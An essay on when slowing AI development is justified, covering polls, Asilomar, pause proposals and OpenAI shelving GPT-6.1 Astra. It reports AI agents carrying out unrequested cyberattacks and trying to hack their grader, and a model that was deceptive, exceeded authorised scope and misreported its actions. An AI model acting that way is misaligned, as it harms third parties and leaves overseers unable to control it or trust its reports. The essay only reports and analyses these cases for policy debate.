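Campaign groups pay for some of the most quoted polls. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter in favour of a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute released the results alongside an open letter in support of a moratorium.

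Gallup's partner had, if anything, the opposite interest from the institute's and still found a large majority for caution, so the institute did not make up the public's support for it. But "provably safe" is a very demanding standard, and people who agree with the statement may mean only that companies should test the product first. The question also leaves out anything they might lose by waiting for proof.

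The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as the question does. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), from another campaign, found that Australians' favourite option was a balance between safety and innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69 per cent chose strict rules over minimal ones. Quoting only the 69 per cent would make many people who prefer a balance look like supporters of strict rules.

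Verasight introduced its question by saying that "some experts" had proposed a pause, and didn't mention that others opposed it. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reduced this problem by asking people to rate both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support".

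A survey question's wording affects answers more when people haven't thought much about the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and found that 44 per cent had used it minimally or not at all. These people may sincerely prefer caution, but a widely publicised cure from AI or a serious accident could change their minds quickly.

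Even a firm preference can be a mistake. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Following that preference would cause deaths if the human sometimes overruled a correct diagnosis. A majority for slower AI could be wrong in the same way, since respondents don't know how many lives AI will save or how much safer a delay would make AI.

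Polls are more relevant to Häggström's demand for consent, because consent depends on what people want. Majorities of Americans have not agreed to the current pace of AI development. But a surgeon must tell patients the dangers of refusing an operation as well as the dangers of having it, and the pollsters who asked about slowing AI have mostly not mentioned the dangers of doing so.

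## How to tell deliberation from obstruction

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly, but that could mean two more weeks of testing or a permanent ban. Supporters of faster development suspect that many requests for time to think are really attempts to stop a technology, and sometimes they are right. For example, MASIPAG, the Philippine group that wants the government to suspend iron-rich rice, argues partly that a new seed won't end poverty, which is an objection no field trial could answer.

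Six questions help to separate a useful delay from one that only blocks:

1. What harm would the delay prevent?
2. What will people do with the time?
3. What would end the delay?
4. How bad is the harm, and could people undo it?
5. Who is counting the cost of waiting?
6. Will rivals slow down too?

### Why these questions matter

Researchers can study a specific harm, and everyone can see when they have dealt with it, whereas a company that slowed down because AI felt too powerful wouldn't know what to fix. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing the company's work in August 2026. One was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity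 ability. Better security and monitoring could address both.

Extra time helps only if people use it, as in Bostrom's timing model. Someone who asks for a six-month delay should be able to name the experiments, rules or repairs the time is for.

The third question matters because a delay can keep being extended. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who balks at cold water, thinks "not yet", and thinks the same a minute later. He adds that this could happen even if nobody was weak-willed, because if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if one international body controls the timing. Writing down a condition in advance makes endless postponement harder.

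Such conditions are difficult to design. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and approval of the next step, once it is safe enough, "green-lighting". Countries can agree to a halt without revealing much to each other. To approve a new model together, they may have to share the algorithms behind it, which their companies want to keep secret. So a treaty may lack a way to restart development because restarting is hard to negotiate, not because its drafters want a permanent ban.

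The fourth question is whether the restraint is proportionate. An irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's workings, deserves a longer wait than selling a drug that its maker can withdraw. Restraint should also be no broader than necessary. If a model might help people make viruses, its maker may be able to restrict what it does in biology and release it for other uses.

People who support a delay should also count its victims, because few others will. Lukas Gloor does this in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, where he writes that a five-year pause would be "very unfortunate" for people who die preventable deaths in that time but, on his assumptions, still better overall. He also thinks critics should judge the best pause that campaigners could realistically get, not one that ignores every side effect. That is fair, but by the same standard, campaigners can't defend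 a perfect pause that no government would carry out.

People who worry about AI disagree about the last question. Some want the leading companies to stop at once, even if no other company does. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker objects in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a lead lets a company delay a risky step or pay for more monitoring. If the leaders stopped, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

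In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a company could pause alone, move its staff to safety research and existing products, and start training again if nobody followed. This answers much of Decker's objection, because the company would risk only part of its lead. But as Irving acknowledges, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

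### The DNA pause of 1974

The best example of a pause that worked comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists also proposed an international conference to decide what to do next.

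About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For example, researchers could use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The general pause had lasted about seven months.

The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. It relaxed them from the end of 1978, as researchers gained experience and did not find the feared hazards. In August 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope research centre made human insulin in bacteria, and the FDA approved it in 1982.

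The pause does well on all six questions. The letter named the harms, covered only certain experiments and led to a meeting where people could end the pause. Other laboratories widely respected the pause, and officials loosened the rules when the evidence improved.

The guidelines did hold up some work. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, which was also trying to make human insulin, took its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England because American rules for human DNA were so strict. Genentech's team avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin gene from chemicals. Patients probably lost little, since they could already take insulin from pigs and cows. A similar delay to the first treatment for a fatal disease would have been much worse.

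Critics complained that the scientists had ruled on their own research. Nearly everyone who made the decisions at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later complained instead that the alarm had been excessive.

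A dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a rough test of whether self-interest had distorted the scientists' judgement. In 1976 the city council held up some of the research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to study it. After several months the panel concluded that the work could proceed under the national guidelines with a few extra precautions. So people with no career at stake reached nearly the same view of the laboratory risks as the scientists. That doesn't answer Kennedy's complaint, which was about who had the right to decide.

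Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier case than AI. The field was small, its members published their work, and hardly anyone had yet invested money in it.

### The 2023 letter and Amodei's objection

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It answers more of the six questions than its critics tend to admit. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check them. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they refused, governments were to impose one.

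The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did worse on the other questions. It listed harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation, but six months of work on safety rules would do little about jobs. The rules were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which nobody knew how to show. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

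In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, mainly because nobody could answer the second question, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't pursue goals coherently or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

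This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause for laboratory research. Pausing then would also have postponed the models that researchers can now learn from. Bostrom's "swift to harbor" rests on the same reasoning. But the letter calling for the pause mainly asked for time to write rules and set up audits, and people could have done that without studying a model that lies. Three years later, Amodei himself was proposing mandatory tests and audits.

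He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He notes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them, and he fears what a more capable swarm would do.

Amodei proposed three steps, which people need not take in order:

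- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether safety promises are true. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

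The first step matters most for the question about rivals. Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed with Amodei within a day, but they could agree without changing anything they did. Without evaluators inside each company, nobody could tell which companies had slowed down.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models.

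### Is a year or two worth it?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also cares about the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The opening formula gives a rough idea of how much safer AI would have to become.

Suppose AI could prevent half of all deaths, about 31 million a year, and a two-year slowdown delayed that by the full two years. The delay would lead to 62 million deaths. To save more living people than that on average, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by about 0.8 percentage points. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would be enough, but cutting it from 0.5 per cent to zero would be enough only if future generations also count.

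Lifland and his colleagues have modelled how much the measures under discussion would delay the point at which AI could fully automate AI research and, later, nearly all white-collar work. Their middle estimates are delays of less than two years, but the ranges are very wide.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model to improve the next | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
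| Wait 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

They estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model's pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

These numbers are a problem for both sides. If Amodei needs a year or two, a 60-day wait isn't enough, and he has to rely on his other proposals. But a critic can't count a six-week postponement as a six-week delay in cures if it slows AI by three days. Anyone who says a measure is too weak to make AI safer should be equally doubtful that it will kill many patients.

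### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

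Customers did lose a model that people had expected to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The faults would have mattered most in those tasks, since someone who leaves an AI to work alone depends on it to stay within its limits and report honestly. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and the wait was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

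This delay was narrow, had a specific reason and a small downside, and didn't depend on what rivals did. Its weakness is the one Kennedy saw at Asilomar. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the next model passed because it was better or because the company wanted to sell it.

OpenAI has gone some way towards fixing this. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper treats a full "safety case", a structured argument of the kind used in other dangerous industries, as a distant goal because each new level of AI is hard to predict. OpenAI has since proposed that all laboratories show adequate safeguards before exceeding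 agreed limits on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a laboratory would have to do to exceed it. Both details are needed to prevent a company from approving itself or a hostile regulator from never approving anyone.

### Bans with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, name a specific and irreversible harm. They wrote with several colleagues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

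The delay argument assumes that a launch would bring benefits, which caution then postpones. People who believe a launch would kill everyone reject that assumption. In their view, there are no benefits to postpone, and someone who dies of cancer during the ban hasn't lost a cure that AI would have delivered. To persuade them, critics of the ban have to show that the first superintelligence would probably work, and they can't show that by counting today's deaths.

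Whether a demand for caution is proportionate also depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. In a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This follows fairly directly if extinction is otherwise almost certain. But if the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, a policy that adds even a small chance of nuclear war could easily do more harm than it prevents. A demand this extreme needs much better evidence than a request for 60 days of testing.

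Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have no time limit, but that they do seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest genetically engineering extraordinarily clever people to help the world build it safely. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so the delay would last decades. At the current rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in 25 years. The plan includes a condition for ending the ban, but no intermediate steps that inspectors could check.

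The other prominent proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, the bill is out of proportion to the harm it is meant to prevent. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would target a particular activity and let companies keep selling their existing products.

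### Fourteen ways a pause can backfire

Even a pause with a good purpose can go wrong. Bostrom lists fourteen ways, which fall into six groups.

| What goes wrong | How |
|---|---|
| Timing | People pause too early and won't do it again when it matters. Or nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. |
| Badly written rules | Paperwork slows useful products and crowds out real safety work. |
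| Work moves elsewhere | Less careful companies or countries take over. A national security exemption shifts work to the military. Countries that signed a treaty cheat, or come into conflict over suspected cheating. |
| Political reaction | Governments notice how important AI is and race harder. Some campaigners become violent and debate polarises. AI companies close ranks against safety researchers. |
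| Harm during the wait | The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left. The world stays exposed to dangers that better AI could reduce. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps forward when the pause ends. |
| Nobody lets go | Enforcement makes governments more totalitarian. The pause becomes a permanent ban. |

Bostrom finds these dangers "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. All the political dangers, and the loss of credibility after a false alarm, come from campaigning for a pause and could happen even if no pause followed. He acknowledges that failed campaigns can also do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

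Some of the dangers also rule out others or make them less likely. If AI work moves to other countries, the pause can't permanently end AI. Enforcement tight enough to stop work everywhere would make cheating less of a problem but a permanent ban more likely. A critic who counts all fourteen dangers against a single pause is exaggerating, although any pause will be exposed to several.

The six questions would help with some of these problems. A pause with a specific purpose is less likely to produce useless paperwork, and one with an end date is less likely to become permanent. The questions would do little about military exemptions, which a government might insist on however well the rest of the plan was written.

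### Building the brakes

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, accepts many of the same dangers and still argues for restraint, because making each new level of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the research. If people don't have enough time before the next level arrives, humanity could be destroyed. In his view, someone who agrees that this could realistically happen but rules out slowing down has in effect decided that in such a case "our plan is to die".

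He puts most weight on having the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows it is necessary, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would also use the brakes substantially as AI became more powerful, even though slowing down would hurt people alive today. He is much less confident about slowing down in practice, particularly through international agreements, which he worries would concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

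Governments could slow frontier AI by limiting who gets chips, because it needs huge numbers of them from a small group of suppliers. But researchers would keep finding better algorithms, which are much harder to monitor, so the limits would become less effective the longer they lasted. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a hidden data centre would need only a ninth of the computing power to train the same model.

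The option is the part of his case to which the delay argument hardly applies. Installing inspectors and learning to track chips need not postpone any cure, just as fitting brakes to a car doesn't slow it down. An opponent could reply that governments tend to use the powers they have. That danger is real and justifies strict conditions on using the option, but it is a poor reason not to have the option at all.

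### Would a pause ever end?

The dispute about permanence is partly about money. wolajacy thinks a pause would break the momentum of investment and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks a long stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who fear one to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She also thinks that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that bad regulation would usually cause some unintended slowing.

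Her second claim is hasty, because a rule that drove AI research into secret military programmes would do more than slow it. Her first claim has some support from history. Besides the DNA pause, flu researchers halted certain experiments on bird flu in January 2012, announcing a 60-day pause, and resumed them a year later. The US government suspended funding for some similar work in 2014 and lifted the suspension three years later.

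Nuclear power is the best evidence for the objection. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, but most of its pre-Fukushima reactors were still closed a decade later. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011. Pauses often overrun, and public fear can keep a technology shut down in a country for decades. Such a long shutdown seems less likely with AI, which more people already use every day and which rival governments want for their own security.

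OpenAI's experience slightly supports Grace's argument. The company paused frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards, and the company launched it within days. Investors didn't abandon AI, but a few weeks at one company can't show how they would react to a worldwide stop.

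A small chance that a pause will last for decades can add years to its expected length. If a two-year pause has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a 50-year one, its expected length is 6.8 years. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected length is about 2.5 years. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, as assumed earlier, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by 2.6 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 in the second to offset the deaths from delay.

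Even if Grace is right that people would eventually start again, that may be little comfort to anyone now alive. On a person-affecting view, a 60-year stop is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because most people alive today would die before it ended. On the impersonal view, a 60-year stop hardly matters, provided that humanity survives the wait. Some of the argument about whether a pause would be "permanent" is therefore about whether to measure it against the lifetimes of people now alive or the lifetime of humanity.

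### Could an obstructer pass?

Someone who wants to stop a technology can learn to give the right answers. They can name a frightening harm, promise research and set a condition that nobody could meet, such as "full scientific certainty", the standard the Philippine appeals court applied to Golden Rice. It therefore helps to ask which result would satisfy them, whether any existing technology has ever met that standard, and who decides. Their behaviour afterwards is even better evidence. The biologists relaxed their rules when the feared hazards failed to appear, whereas an obstructer would have asked for another study.

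The six questions test a plan and can't show why somebody supports it, so a person with selfish motives can pass them honestly. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a competitor that would have gained from a pause at the leading laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing power in September 2026 and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while Sam Altman was discussing a slowdown with staff. A company that can't serve more customers may have less to lose by slowing down. Neither fact makes the proposed pause a bad one.

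A sincere critic can also fail to answer these questions well. When Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, she could name nerve damage as a harm, but not the birth defects the drug turned out to cause. She was still right to wait, because the company's safety data were poor. "Nobody has done the tests" should therefore count as an answer to the first question, at least when the tests would take little time relative to the harm they might prevent. The question about rivals is unfair to a patients' group or a small country, which may have no influence over them.

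Deliberation can also end in a refusal. Governments that banned leaded petrol didn't have to give refineries a list of conditions for bringing it back. It is reasonable to ask people who want a permanent ban what evidence would change their minds, but not to insist that they plan for the technology's return.

The same question applies to people who want speed. Someone who opposed the six-month pause and the 60-day and 14-day waits, and can't describe any test result that would justify a delay, isn't deliberating either. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be easier to check if the company named in advance the results that would persuade it. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than a promise, because the company gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks.
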